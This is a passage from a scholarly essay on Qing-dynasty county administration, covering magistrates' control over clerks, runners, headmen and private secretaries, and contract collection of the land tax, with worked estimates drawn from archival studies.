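Liu Heng, the magistrate who cut the runners, tried to supervise the clerks' work directly. According to his biography, he believed that an official had to do the work himself. He employed no doorkeepers, and hung a gong in the hall that anyone with a complaint could strike to get a hearing. He set long tables on the left and right of the hall, each divided into sections for the six offices. A clerk put his papers on the left-hand table and struck a chime, and Liu fetched them, checked them and put them on the right-hand table for the clerk to collect. Adachi warns that this picture is idealized, but it suggests how much a magistrate would have had to do to supervise the work itself. Even under this system, the clerks would still have drafted every paper.

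Reed's evidence therefore suggests that a magistrate had real power over any clerk who had fallen out with his colleagues, and much less over an office whose clerks got on with each other.

### Governing through unpaid local men

Clerks and runners belonged to a larger group of people who did the state's work without a salary. Philip Huang argues in *Between Informal Mediation and Formal Adjudication* (1993) that much of Qing government took place in a "third realm", where officials and local society worked together. He studied 628 lawsuits about land, debt, marriage and inheritance: 308 from Ba County, 118 from Baodi near Beijing, and 202 from Danshui and Xinzhu in northern Taiwan.

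Only about a third of these suits reached a formal court session. After someone filed a complaint, relatives and neighbours usually tried again to settle the dispute while the magistrate wrote a comment on the complaint. He might doubt the plaintiff's story, ask to see a deed or order an investigation, and both sides took this into account as they bargained. Huang counts 126 suits that were settled informally at this stage. If he is right, a magistrate could influence a dispute's outcome without holding a hearing, by giving the parties an idea of how he would judge it. Some parties may have settled mainly because going on would have cost too much.

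The typical figure of the third realm was the local headman, or *xiangbao*. In nineteenth-century Baodi, the community nominated him, the magistrate confirmed him, and he looked after about twenty villages without pay. Ba County had various kinds of headmen, who pressed people to pay taxes, kept order and settled disputes. A register from 1762 lists an average of 3.4 headmen for each of the county's 84 subdistricts, so the total was probably close to 300. Yan and Cao argue that these men did most of the work of governing the countryside between 1736 and 1850. Even when the magistrates wanted gentry to lead the local militia, the headmen ran it.

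Headmen let the magistrate gather information and get things done without relying entirely on runners. They were an imperfect check on the staff because the punishments office managed their appointments and the magistrate often sent them out with runners.

The court worried about how much magistrates left to such men. From 1765 the code forbade magistrates to hand minor disputes to headmen and required them to judge these cases themselves. Huang found no suits in Ba County that the magistrate had nevertheless told runners or headmen to deal with, but he found 6 in Baodi and 31 in Danshui and Xinzhu. He attributes the difference to growing caseloads, since the Ba County files stop in 1853 and most of those from Danshui and Xinzhu date from the 1870s and 1880s. That is plausible, but the files also come from different places, so local habit may explain some of the difference.

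Clerks could be mediators too. Li Chaokai describes a case in Taiwan in 1783, in which three men persuaded a plaintiff called Liu Yuan to drop a suit against Pan Shiwan, a member of the Anli community's leading family. The settlement describes the mediators only as local residents, but one of them, Zhang Renfeng, was a clerk in the subprefect's yamen whose family had married into Pan's. Zhang was useful because he knew how the yamen worked and people listened to him. But an official who read the settlement would not have learned from it that a clerk had helped end a case against a relative by marriage.

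### Shares in Changhua

The Taiwanese contracts for shares in clerkships look like the opposite of Reed's orderly offices. Clerks in Ba County rose through sponsorship and rank, whereas a man in Changhua could apparently buy the right to do a clerk's work on certain days. The Changhua clerks treated a public post much like a business, and splitting a business into shares was normal commercial practice, including in Ba County. Adachi cites Tan Shilong, who had an interest in a portering business divided into eight shares and leased out five-tenths of one share and three-tenths of another.

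Their trade still depended on the magistrate. Su Fa, who sold some of his days in the punishments office in 1790, had received them three years earlier from an acting magistrate who was recruiting clerks during the Lin Shuangwen rebellion. According to Li, Su gave the buyer that magistrate's licence along with the contract. He kept the fifteenth day of each odd-numbered month. The buyer, Huang Gao, already worked in the same office, so a sale did not necessarily bring in an outsider.

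Su's licence fits Reed's point that the staff wanted official recognition, but it also shows how little control granting that recognition could give a magistrate. The contract calls the man who issued the licence a former acting magistrate. He was gone by 1790, but the licence was still worth money to two clerks, who used it for a criminal deal.

Other sales spread the posts to more people. In 1768 two men paid 600 dollars for days in the revenue office of the subprefect for indigenous affairs. Later Zhang Shengzu, who held business in two of that yamen's offices, sold it to four partners, also for 600 dollars. In 1796 one of the partners passed half of his share to two men from the Anli community, so members of a group that had suffered from clerks became clerks. Li also found that sons and apprentices followed their fathers and masters into the work, so inheritance was more important in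 Changhua than Jin Jingxiu's career suggests.

Runners worked in teams. Yang Feng, the runner whom the Changhua magistrate assigned to the Anli community, had a team of at least ten people, including a manager, a bookkeeper, helpers and probably a cook. The magistrate had approved Yang, but Yang chose the other members of his team. Some runners' teams included their sons, brothers or nephews. The community's account book names at least 133 runners and helpers from the Changhua yamen, and Li estimates that there were 500 or more.

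Regular fees did not necessarily reassure residents. Pan Zhaomin, the Anli man whom the clerk Ye Run had accused of stirring up lawsuits, copied out charms for curing illness, getting rid of termites and much else. The largest group were spells in his own language, Pazeh, to stop clerks and runners from extorting money.

### One busy county

Chongqing was an unusual county seat. By the end of the dynasty its magistrate received more than 10,000 lawsuits a year, according to Adachi. That much business allowed clerks to specialize and brought in enough income to be worth dividing by written agreement. A poor county with a dozen clerks may have needed neither specialization nor written agreements. The prefect and the circuit intendant also had offices in the city, so the staff of Ba County worked under closer observation than most. Reed's evidence comes mostly from the nineteenth century, when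 the yamen was growing quickly. Yu suggests treating Reed's account as an ideal type, a model to compare other counties with, since they may have worked differently.

The archive also has gaps that make the magistrate's control harder to judge. It records quarrels that reached the magistrate, but has few traces of clerks who gave up cases because their colleagues had frightened them. In Huang's Ba County sample, 109 of the 308 files end with a summons ordering runners to bring the parties in, and there is no record of what happened next. The parties may have settled, or the runners may have taken money to go away. The clerks kept the files, and another 20 have pages missing or damaged.

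## The private secretary: the magistrate's check on the clerks, or another power over him

A magistrate who wanted to know what his clerks were doing could hire a private secretary, who understood the paperwork as well as they did and owed them nothing. Officials paid heavily for these secretaries. Some historians see the secretary as the magistrate's best defence against his clerks, while others think he became the real head of the office.

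### The daily work

Legal secretaries handled lawsuits and crimes, and tax secretaries handled revenue and accounts. But according to Chen, many men trained for both jobs, moved back and forth between them, or did both at once.

When someone filed a complaint, the legal secretary usually read it and drafted the comment that the magistrate issued in his own name. According to Philip Huang, hints in these comments led many parties to settle out of court. Those hints were often the secretary's words. If the case went to a hearing, the secretary drafted the ruling as well. A homicide or a robbery took much more work, because the magistrate had to report it to his superiors, and the testimony, the facts and the article of the penal code had to fit together. The prefect, the provincial judge and the governor read these reports in turn, and the Ministry of Justice reviewed every case that called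 for exile or worse.

The tax secretary checked the clerks' registers against what the county owed and what the runners had brought in. His work mattered most when one magistrate handed over to another. The incoming magistrate had to compare the treasury and granaries with the books before accepting the handover, because he could be liable for any shortage he missed. The clerks knew those books well, so he needed someone on his own side who could read them.

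Wan Weihan's eighteenth-century handbook *Muxue juyao* ("Essentials of the Secretary's Learning") suggests the range of a secretary's work. Its twenty or so headings include robbery, homicide, runaways, taxes, the handover of accounts, famine relief, irrigation, licensed brokers and locust control.

For all this, a secretary still worked mostly on papers that clerks had given him.

### Training, pay and the freedom to resign

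Most secretaries had studied for the civil service examinations. Tsai notes in *The Legal Ethos of Late Imperial China* that men who failed them often made a living as legal and financial advisers to officials. Chen found that the usual apprenticeship of two or three years could stretch to almost ten. Gong E, a well-known legal secretary of the late eighteenth century, wrote that out of a thousand trainees no more than a hundred finished, and that out of a hundred who looked for a post only a few dozen found one.

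Family connections helped a man become a private secretary. Shanyin and Kuaiji, the two counties that supplied half of Shandong's secretaries in 1773, were both in Shaoxing prefecture, where some families specialized in this work. By the 1730s one branch of the Wang family in the Shanyin village of Niangchuan had produced at least ten private secretaries in three generations, and only three officials. The Gao lineage of the same county listed about a dozen secretaries in the seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries. A young man from such a family could learn from his uncles and find his first employer through them.

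The best-known secretary, Wang Huizu (1730–1807), also came from Shaoxing. His year-by-year autobiography, translated in part as *A Private Secretary's Itinerant Life*, covers his thirty-four years in the profession. His father, a county jail warden, died when he was a boy, and two widowed mothers brought him up. In 1752 he went to work for three taels a month under his father-in-law, who had just become a magistrate. He did not mean to make a career of it. He studied law in his spare time with a man from Zhuji, another Shaoxing county, then assisted a legal expert at Wuxi. Meanwhile he kept taking the provincial examination, and passed in 1768 on his ninth attempt.

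When Wang started, a legal secretary earned at most about 260 taels a year and a tax secretary 220. People called one man Dong Three Hundred because he would not work for less than 300. By 1784 some secretaries were getting 800. Wang also cared how an employer treated him. In 1754 he turned down 160 taels a year from a salt merchant who received people lying on a couch, and took 24 from a prefect, Hu Wenbo, who he thought would be polite to him.

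Three years later he quarrelled with Hu. Hu wanted to impeach a grain transport officer who had offended him, and Wang objected that the man had only said the wrong thing. Wang resigned and went home. Within about a month Hu sent a relative with a letter of apology, and after two or three more appeals Wang came back. In *Zuozhi yaoyan*, the handbook he wrote in 1785 after leaving his last post, he advised secretaries to tell their employers everything they thought and to leave if they could not agree.

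A good secretary could find work elsewhere, so he could threaten to leave far more credibly than a clerk, who was tied to one county. A magistrate who valued him had some reason to listen.

### Nine hundred names

Most secretaries left no autobiography, and historians know how common they were mainly because a 1772 regulation required provincial officials to send lists of them to Beijing. Chen used the surviving lists from 1773 to 1775, which name nearly nine hundred men, most of whom appear in no other source. Each entry gives the secretary's name and home, the official he worked for and when he started. Some also give his age, degree and duties.

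Most of these lists cover only the offices of provincial officials and circuit intendants, well above the county. Complete lists that go down to the counties survive for Shandong in all three years and for Fujian in 1775. In 1775, Shandong's 117 county and prefectural offices employed 202 secretaries. Chen applies that rate to the whole empire, which had about 1,680 such offices:

202 ÷ 117 ≈ 1.73 secretaries per office

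1.73 × 1,680 ≈ 2,900 secretaries

Another 210 to 240 men worked for the 145 or so higher officials, for a total of more than 3,000 at any one time. Chen (2015), in *Legal Specialists and Judicial Administration in Late Imperial China, 1651-1912*, had already reached a similar figure, and put the total between 1711 and 1911 at about 30,000. Chen reached the larger figure by assuming that the number of posts stayed constant for two centuries and that each man worked for twenty years.

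The main assumption behind the figure of 2,900 is that the rest of the empire resembled Shandong. Fujian had more secretaries per office (144 in 74 offices, or about 1.94 each), but Chen uses Shandong's lower rate to be cautious. He also compares the higher offices, using lists from thirteen provinces in 1773. These offices averaged about 1.57 secretaries each, with Shandong near the bottom of the range and Fujian towards the top, so neither looks very unusual. But this is indirect evidence about counties, since a provincial judge and the magistrate of a poor county did not need the same help.

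Chen argues that county and prefectural offices generally hired more secretaries than the offices above them. That holds for Fujian but not for Shandong in 1775, where eight higher offices had 14 secretaries, an average of 1.75 each. The combined rate for prefectures and counties also does not show how many secretaries a typical magistrate had.

The lists probably missed some people, because officials who broke the rules had reason to leave names out. Wang, for example, worked in Haining, in his home province of Zhejiang, in 1773 and 1774, although the rules then barred him from serving there. An earlier estimate does not depend on the lists. In a memorial of 1736, Zhang Yunsui, the governor of Yunnan, repeated the Ministry of Personnel's statement that there were "no fewer than several thousand" private secretaries.

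If every county and prefecture had employed one secretary, there would have been 1,680, and at Fujian's rate there would have been nearly 3,300. The main finding, that hiring a specialist was normal, holds for almost any number in between. In 1775 every county and prefecture in Shandong reported at least one.

But one or two secretaries could not read everything the clerks wrote in a yamen with a staff of a hundred or more. They presumably gave most of their time to serious crimes and the tax accounts, where a mistake could get the magistrate dismissed, and much less to checking what a clerk charged for copying a petition.

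### The magistrate's own man

A secretary lived in the yamen, apart from his family, and the magistrate paid him. This should have made him more loyal to the magistrate than any clerk was. Wang thought a good secretary treated the magistrate's responsibilities as his own.

Wang's second handbook describes how he tried to do this in criminal cases. Zhu Zheng (朱正, 2015) reprints the passage in an essay on the historian Hu Shi, who admired it. Wang wrote that a sentence rested on the suspect's confession, but a clerk recorded it, and nobody could be sure that he had not twisted it. So in every case that might lead to penal servitude or worse, Wang stood behind the courtroom and listened. If an answer sounded forced, he had the magistrate question the suspect again, sometimes for eight or nine sessions, even when the magistrate was reluctant. He also often warned magistrates not to be too quick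 to use torture.

This gave the magistrate a second account of what had happened in his courtroom, from a man who knew which details the law required.

Wang traced the habit to a case at Pinghu, in Zhejiang, around the New Year of 1763. An army deserter called Big Sheng had confessed to robbing a traveller named Jiang on a boat. The draft confession covered everything from who planned the robbery to how the gang divided the loot, and Jiang had recognized a blue cotton quilt found with the gang. The magistrate, Liu, asked Wang to come back from his holiday and put the papers in order.

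That night Wang had Liu question the suspects again while he listened outside. Big Sheng was calm and seemed to be reciting, and all eight members of the gang used the same words. The next night Liu changed the charges and questioned them separately. Some confessed, others protested their innocence, and their stories no longer matched. Wang then collected twenty old and new quilts like the one in evidence, secretly marked the original and mixed it in. None of the suspects could pick it out. It turned out that Big Sheng expected to die for desertion anyway and had made up the robbery, and his followers had gone along with him.

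The suspects had lied in these confessions, and the clerks had apparently written down what they said. Nothing in Wang's account suggests that the clerks falsified anything. But if Liu had relied on the written record, he might have sent several men to their deaths for a robbery they had not committed.

Wang came into more direct conflict with clerks in 1783 at Gui'an, also in Zhejiang. People there often brought false accusations that dragged in innocent people. Wang and the magistrate, Wang Qingchuan, began keeping written complaints in the inner office of the yamen, which gave clerks and runners less chance to use them to demand money from the people named. They summoned the parties and any necessary witnesses for questioning at once, and punished the plaintiff if the accusation was false. Wang also pressed the magistrate to act against gamblers, swindlers and shady brokers who were bribing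 officials and clerks, and many of the clerks were furious with him.

Little except his own conscience kept a secretary honest in work like this. Ruan (2025), in *From Hidden to Prominent*, argues that Wang's careful procedure grew out of his belief in karmic retribution. Wang wrote as though he believed in it. He said he had seen secretaries grow rich on bribes and extortion, then fall ill, die young or lose their children. A secretary who did not share this belief could take the money and let the magistrate answer for the result, as the worst of them did by Wang's account.

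Wang is an atypical witness. He was known for his books on local administration, and in his autobiography he presents himself as one of the few upright men in a declining profession. But he does name employers, places and disputes, and his picture of himself as a difficult colleague is believable, since he quotes his old employer Liu Xianpu saying that nobody else in the yamen had liked him.

### The man behind the courtroom

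The Pinghu case also supports the opposite view, that the secretary was another power over the magistrate. Liu sat on the bench, but Wang decided that the confession was not good enough, told Liu to ask again and prepared the test with the quilts. Wang was the judge in that case, if the judge is the person who decides when the evidence is sufficient.

Chen (2024), in *Legal Specialization, Juridical Capital, and Technocracy in Late Imperial Chinese Governance*, calls private legal advisers the de facto judges in probably most local governments and adds that they also influenced how the imperial government was organized. Complaints about officials' dependence on advisers go back almost to the start of the dynasty. In 1651 the Shunzhi emperor lamented that less experienced officials relied "completely" on private advisers for their paperwork and judicial reports. He had just turned thirteen,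 so someone around him probably supplied the observation. In 1707 Chen Wenguang, who had worked as a legal adviser for three decades, wrote much the same thing about both law and taxes. In a 1736 memorial, Zhang Yunsui said that officials of every rank, from governors-general down to magistrates, had so much to do that they had to hire advisers to help with all their documents. He wanted the new Qianlong emperor to control how officials hired and recommended them.

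These men had different reasons for saying so. The emperor wanted his officials to do their own work, and Chen Wenguang had an interest in making his profession look important. Zhang had the least obvious motive to exaggerate, and his wording is the mildest, since an official who needs help with his documents may still decide what they say. All three describe how much officials depended on secretaries, but none gives a case in which a secretary overruled his employer.

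The ideal that an official should do his own work influenced all these complaints. Fu Wei points out that when the paperwork went wrong, Qing officials and scholars tended to say that government depended on having the right men in office. By that standard, any reliance on a hired specialist looked like a failing.

A better argument for the secretary's power is based on his connections to the secretaries who reviewed his work. When a county sent up a report on a homicide, the provincial judge's own legal secretary usually studied it and advised whether to accept it or send it back. He might be more inclined to accept it if he and the county's secretary had learned from the same teacher or came from the same place. A magistrate therefore had a reason to hire a man with friends in the offices that reviewed the county's reports, and to hesitate before dismissing him.

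The 1774 list for Jiangsu, which Chen prints, shows where such connections could have formed. Of the 17 secretaries in the province's ten higher offices, 12 came from Zhejiang, six of them from Shaoxing. The governor's legal secretary came from Kuaiji and his tax secretary from Shanyin, both counties in Shaoxing. Two of the provincial judge's three legal secretaries came from the same two counties. A county secretary from Shaoxing would have had fellow natives reading his reports in both the governor's and the judge's offices. The governor, Sazai, assured the emperor that his officials' secretaries did not collude, but reporting collusion would have got him into trouble.

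The list records only birthplaces, so it doesn't show friendships, and Shaoxing did not dominate everywhere. In Yunnan in 1773, only five of the 13 secretaries in the higher offices came from Zhejiang, Shaoxing's province. Wang's career shows more clearly how the connections worked. After leaving his father-in-law, he went to a prefect who had once served under the same man, and later he advised one of his own teachers, who had become a magistrate. In 1780 a senior official inspecting Zhejiang's schools asked another magistrate to release Wang to work for the inspector's kinsman, Wang Qingchuan. Wang Qingchuan was the magistrate he later served at Gui'an.

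Secretaries also competed with each other, so their shared profession did not unite them. In 1765 a prefect praised Wang to the magistrate who employed him, and the other secretaries grew jealous and tried to get him fired. They failed because the magistrate trusted him, and they gave up once the prefect's good opinion became well known. Wang complained that over the years other secretaries had often tried to sabotage his projects.

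The secretary still had interests of his own. His next job might depend on relatives, former employers and other secretaries as much as on the magistrate who was paying him. Most of the time this probably did the magistrate no harm, because a secretary who kept getting his employers into trouble would not have earned good recommendations. The danger arose when the magistrate's interests conflicted with those of the secretary's friends. If a prisoner appealed and the file showed that a previous secretary, now working for the provincial judge, had mishandled the case, the current secretary might have preferred to leave the file alone.

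The argument that the clerks governed rests on four premises, and not all of them hold for the secretary. He had knowledge the magistrate lacked, and his aims might differ from the magistrate's. But he rarely stayed on long after the magistrate left, and he had no runners of his own to carry out his decisions. Whatever he drafted needed the magistrate's name and seal. Even Hu Wenbo, who thought highly enough of Wang to beg him to return, took his advice often but not always, and when Wang could not persuade Hu, he could only leave.

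### Secret notebooks and printed books

A secretary's power also depended on how hard he was to replace, and secretaries tried to keep their expertise scarce. Many recorded notes, new laws and useful cases in notebooks or in the margins of their own copies of the penal code. After twenty years of practice, such a collection was worth a good deal to other specialists and to officials. The owner might show it only to relatives and students, so that outsiders could not easily learn what he knew.

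Many of these texts circulated in manuscript until the end of the dynasty, but others were printed. Secretaries often published late in their careers, when they had less to lose from competition. By publishing, a secretary could gain a reputation and answer the common charge that secretaries were corrupt. Secretaries also felt some duty to teach others to handle the law properly. They usually asked an employer or a senior official for a preface, and some officials paid for the printing or got their subordinates to subscribe.

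Printed commentaries spread one man's knowledge well beyond his students. Harvard's *Legal codes, statutes, and casebooks* describes a commentary published in 1715 by Shen Zhiqi, himself a legal secretary. The government drew on it for the official commentary of 1725 and for later revisions of the code. Litigation masters, who illegally wrote complaints for paying clients, also bought or copied such commentaries, so the secretary's knowledge became available to the people whose deceptions he was meant to detect.

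Handbooks did not make good secretaries cheap. By Wang's account, the highest salaries roughly tripled between the 1750s and the 1780s, though rising prices probably explain part of the increase. Yet Gong E, writing not long afterwards, thought that most trained men could not find a post. If so, employers were paying such high salaries for more than training. They may have been paying for experience and judgment, or for a name that the provincial judge's secretary would recognize, none of which a handbook could supply.

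Like Wu Tingdong, other officials trained at the Ministry of Justice kept hiring secretaries. When Hua Jie was provincial judge of Zhili, the province around Beijing, he employed Xie Chengjun, whose treatise on the yearly review of death sentences circulated in manuscript and in print.

Individual secretaries did not stay anywhere for long. Wang counted sixteen good employers in his thirty-four years as a secretary, about two years each, which is shorter than the average magistrate's stay. The Shaoxing families lasted much longer, because each generation trained and placed the next. The books also lasted longer. Chen counts more than fifty reprints and new editions of Yao Run's commentary on the code between 1824 and 1910, as other people kept it up to date after Yao died in 1830.

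But neither the families nor the books belonged to any one county. At Gui'an, Wang Qingchuan resigned in 1785 to look after his mother, and his secretary, Wang Huizu, went home in the eighth month. The next secretary there could soon read Wang Huizu's methods in print, but he would still have had to find out for himself which brokers were paying which clerks, and most of the people who could have told him were clerks.

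## Who held the tax records

A tax secretary could check a clerk's sums, but he could not tell from a register whether the person named in it still owned the land, or was even alive. The argument that the staff governed assumes that only they knew such things. The land tax is a good test of that assumption, because a magistrate could lose his post over a large enough shortfall.

### The chest at the yamen

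The law was meant to keep clerks and runners away from taxpayers' money. Each household had to seal its silver in a packet, take it to the county seat and drop it into a locked chest at the yamen. Zhou Jian (周健, 2012) finds in *清代中后期田赋征收中的书差包征* ("Contract Collection of the Land Tax by Clerks and Runners in the Mid and Late Qing") that this procedure had spread to most provinces by the early eighteenth century. A clerk looked the household up in the register and gave it one part of a three-part receipt. The county kept another part, and the runner for that area kept the third, so the magistrate could see who had not paid.

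To collect taxes, the magistrate needed two up-to-date registers. One listed every plot of land, with its boundaries, owner and a map. The other listed what each taxpayer owed, which depended on the size and grade of their plots.

The Qing never surveyed the whole country's land. Some provinces drew up new land registers in the late seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, while others kept using Ming ones. Officials in Zhejiang reported in 1774 that counties neither used their land registers nor entered new owners in them, because plots changed hands every few years. The Taiping war then destroyed most of the registers in the south, so a nineteenth-century magistrate usually had only the list of taxpayers.

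One entry from Jingui county in Jiangsu, dated 1901, lists the name Jin Shunda, 0.165 *mu* of land (about 110 square metres) and a tax of 0.019 tael. It gives no address or location for the land. Jin Shunda might have been the taxpayer, the taxpayer's dead grandfather or the man who had sold him the plot. Other entries are in the names of family halls and temples.

Land buyers were supposed to report to the yamen within a month, pay a deed tax of 3 percent and have the land tax moved to their own name. Many avoided the deed tax by settling the matter privately with a village tax clerk. In Sichuan, some families split their land among a dozen names, and some people still owed tax on fields they had sold.

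Paying at the chest was also slow and expensive. A county had tens of thousands of households, and in the area around Suzhou most paid within the same ten or fifteen days each season. The clerks had to count, weigh and test each payment, so people could wait three or four days. Luo Dichu, magistrate of Jianli in Hubei, estimated in 1899 that the trip often cost a household more than twenty times its tax. Ding Richang, governor of Jiangsu in the 1860s, thought barely one or two households in ten paid at the chest.

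### From the magistrate to the farm

Most counties relied at least partly on contract collection, in which clerks and runners delivered an agreed sum and kept whatever else they could collect. Zhou Jian uses reports on many counties to reconstruct how this worked.

The magistrate knew the total he owed the province, but very little about who would pay it. If he was less than 10 percent short, he lost a year's salary and could not be promoted. If he was 10 to 40 percent short, he dropped one to four grades in rank, and if he was short by half or more, he lost his post. Under a contract he got his quota on time, plus a surplus for himself.

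The head tax clerk, from the revenue office, took on the contract for the whole county. According to a memorial of 1822, candidates went to the provincial capital to meet a new magistrate before he reached his county and offered him 2,000 to 5,000 taels for the post. The successful candidate knew what each district owed and controlled the receipts. He often borrowed from rich households or money shops, with the receipts as security, to pay the magistrate before the tax came in.

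Village tax clerks knew who owned the land. Each looked after a district, recorded sales and inheritances there, and drew up its part of the county's register every year. They were usually not on the yamen's staff list and received almost no official pay. They charged for recording transfers and delivering tax bills, and in some counties they collected the tax as well. Danyang in Jiangsu had nearly 200 of these clerks in the 1860s, and Jianli had more than 3,000 in 1899.

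Elsewhere, runners collected the tax. Registered runners often sold this work to local men, who knew where people lived and which of them would pay without resisting. In Jianyang, Fujian, runners drew lots for the districts and sold them for about ten silver dollars each. The buyer paid the tax in advance, took the receipts to the villages and kept whatever he collected above his costs. A household could no longer pay at the chest once a runner had its receipt.

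The taxpayer knew his own land, but he had to get the receipt from the man who was asking him for money.

Xu Taiying, a magistrate in Hunan in the late 1840s, described the same chain from the magistrate's side. The magistrate did not worry about unpaid tax because his clerk would deliver it, the clerk did not worry because the runners would advance the money, and the runners did not worry because the magistrate would make the taxpayers repay them. So even the runners, who knew the villages best, relied on the magistrate's power to punish.

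### What happened to one tael

Not everyone paid through this chain. In Jiangxia, Hubei, the land tax was just over 50,000 taels. Big households paid about 4,300 and others paid 14,000 at the chest, while runners collected more than 31,000, or about 60 percent, from small households. In Yin county, Zhejiang, in the early 1850s, gentry and rich families paid in red packets at about 2,000 copper cash per tael of tax, while ordinary people paid about 3,000 through clerks and runners.

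Zhou Jian has no complete account of a single payment, so the following calculation is only an illustration. It combines the prices from Yin with an interest rate of 40 percent, which the official Hu Linyi mentioned in an 1853 letter about clerks' borrowing in another province. It also assumes that 2,000 cash covered everything the yamen demanded for one tael of tax, and that the head clerk had borrowed the full amount.

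3,000 − 2,000 = 1,000 cash left after paying the yamen

2,000 × 0.40 = 800 cash in interest

1,000 − 800 = 200 cash for the head clerk, the village clerk and the runner

Hu also mentioned a rate of 50 percent, which would have left them nothing. Clerks in Yin may have borrowed more cheaply, or borrowed only part of the money, and runners probably added charges for travel and meals. The yamen may also have given the gentry a discount and charged everyone else more to make up for it. But if the loans were nearly as expensive as Hu wrote, much of what a farmer overpaid went to moneylenders.

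Better evidence survives for how the yamen divided its share. In 1899 Xu Zhaowei, who lived in Changshu, Jiangsu, saw a list of what the county's head clerk paid out each year from the grain tax, a separate levy that some provinces owed. These payments totalled more than 20,000 strings of cash. The magistrate received 2,000 *shi* of white rice (a *shi* was roughly 100 litres), and the personal servant in charge of the tax papers got 4,000 silver dollars. The tax secretary got 244 dollars and the legal secretary 122. The barber and the man who tended the tea stove got a few dollars each.

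In Changshu, the head clerk paid the men who were supposed to watch him. The area was one of the most heavily taxed in China, so the sums were probably far above normal. Even so, the payments weaken the case that the tax secretary was an independent check.

### Registers that could be bought

Fang Zongcheng explained in 1863 how the village clerks had come to own their records. The county's revenue clerks had once kept the registers, but after a generation or two they grew lazy, took to drink and opium, and left the collecting to sharp men in the villages. They fell into debt and sold the registers too. In the end, Fang wrote, the yamen's books were accurate only in name and the village books had become the real ones.

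Fang's account relies on the stereotype of the wicked clerk, and laziness may not have been the main cause. The historian Iwai Shigeki traces private ownership of these posts in the lower Yangzi to the change of dynasty in the seventeenth century. However a village clerk had got his book, it was worth money, because it let him charge a fee whenever land changed hands and nobody could easily take over his district without it. A father could leave the book to his son and teach him who was behind each name.

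In Wujin, Jiangsu, clerks kept one private book of changes in ownership and another of what each household owed. They used these to make the new register they gave the yamen each year. The magistrate had no separate record to check it against.

A new magistrate could work out from his own papers the county's quota, how much had reached the treasury, and which names had unpaid receipts. His secretary could check whether the district totals added up. But neither could work out who a taxpayer listed as "Jin Shunda" was or where to find him.

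Some magistrates confiscated the private books, but this did not help much. Surveys made after 1912 found that such books were often no more detailed than the official ones and used codes that outsiders could not read. The magistrate still needed information that the clerk knew from memory. Tan Zhonglin, a provincial governor, said that even the clerks and runners could not untangle every case, so some of the information was probably lost.

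### Why a magistrate would agree to this

Zhou Jian argues that contract collection was a reasonable choice for a magistrate, who lacked the information to collect the tax himself and had little to gain by trying. If he abolished the contract, the clerks might withhold their books and he might miss the quota. Zhou Jian cites an earlier finding that nineteenth-century magistrates usually stayed in a county for little more than a year. A magistrate could therefore damage his career by attempting a reform that would benefit only his successor.

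Zhu Ying, who served as a magistrate in Guangdong for more than twenty years, advised new magistrates to leave tax collection alone if clerks and runners already handled it under contract, because a new magistrate would never recover all the registers. In Jianli in 1857, officials and gentry planned to bring back the chest. The clerks warned that the gentry would get the blame if the grain tax fell short, and nobody was willing to take the risk.

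Provincial finance officials in Hunan noticed that counties where clerks collected the tax under contract usually delivered it in full, while counties where the magistrate collected it often had large arrears. This supports Zhou Jian, although clerks presumably preferred contracts where the tax was easy to collect. Taxpayers paid much more than the state received, and Zhou does not claim that the system was good for the public. The officials who thought contracts convenient for magistrates also thought them bad for the people.

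Some magistrates also came to depend on the head clerk for loans. In Wujin, a magistrate who needed money could borrow thousands from him at once, and was then reluctant to offend him. In Wu county, Ding Richang had the head clerk Guo Youmei dismissed, but the magistrate kept him on under another name. Ding asked what the county would do if Guo fell ill and died.

Magistrates had a similar arrangement with their superiors. Liang Qichao, a reformer who wrote about public finance in the last years of the dynasty, pointed out that the county delivered a fixed sum to the province, which delivered one to Beijing. At each level, officials asked few questions about how the people below them had raised the money.

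### Paying first and suing afterwards

In Ba County, runners and headmen often had to pay other people's tax before they could collect it. At the end of the payment period, the yamen removed the tax chest, called in the runners and headmen, and made them cover what was still unpaid in their areas. They then received the receipts and went to recover the money from the taxpayers. Ono Tatsuya (2015), in *The Relationship between Contract Tax Collection and Lawsuits in the Village Area of Ba County*, studied about eighty files on such advances from 1862 to 1874.

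The magistrate decided when to remove the chest. Zhou Xun, a former magistrate in Sichuan, wrote that the county would miss its deadline if the chest stayed too long, but more households would fall into the hands of the runners if it was removed too early.

The collectors could legally charge interest of 3 percent a month, but their demands could far exceed that, as in a case from 1867. Jin Huanzhang, a senior clerk in the rites office, usually paid the land tax for a widowed relative. While he was away in Chengdu on business, a headman called Chen Shoushan paid it and demanded 40 taels in return. Jin offered to repay the tax with interest, plus 5,000 cash for Chen's travel, but Chen refused.

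The magistrate told the revenue office to work out the widow's tax bill. Her basic assessment was 2.10 taels, but the land tax charged on it came to 3.17. She also owed two surtaxes originally imposed to pay for wars, of 2.42 and 6.93 taels, and 2.10 taels for the courier service.

3.17 + 2.42 + 6.93 + 2.10 = 14.62 taels of tax

14.62 × 0.03 × 2 months = 0.88 taels of interest

14.62 + 0.88 = 15.50 taels

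The magistrate ordered Jin to pay 15.50, less than half of what the headman had demanded. Clerks did the arithmetic, but the magistrate made the decision. Working for the yamen had not protected Jin from being overcharged, though it probably helped him get a hearing.

A ruling did not always end a dispute. In 1864 another headman paid a little over 3 taels on behalf of Zhang Dexiang's family and demanded 48 from them. The family offered 7. The magistrate agreed and let them leave the money with the revenue office, but the headman refused to take it and kept petitioning. The file has no record of a final settlement.

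Most of the suits came from collectors whom taxpayers had not repaid. Early in 1863 the headman Lu Datong sued twenty people, saying that neither he nor the runner had ever known where Zhang Dashun and the others lived. The magistrate sent runners, who found Zhang and several more, and three months later only nine names were left on Lu's list. In another case the list shrank from 33 names to 23, but some of the 23 were new, so it is less clear how much that suit achieved.

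Ono therefore treats lawsuits as part of tax collection. Collectors could threaten a summons when negotiating, and the magistrate wanted them to recover their money so that they could advance the tax again the next year. Lu's complaint also shows that the people at the bottom of the chain did not always know whom to ask for payment.

Some taxpayers used the courts to correct the register. Li Kunshan and his relatives had sold thirteen pieces of land to Wang Deshun, who neither paid the tax nor had it transferred to his own name. When a headman sued over the unpaid tax in 1867, the yamen summoned Li because the register still listed the land under his family's names. Li showed that the land was now Wang's and asked for a summons against him. The magistrate, who had learned who owned the land through the lawsuit rather than from a village clerk's book, agreed.

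### The missing land in Luyi

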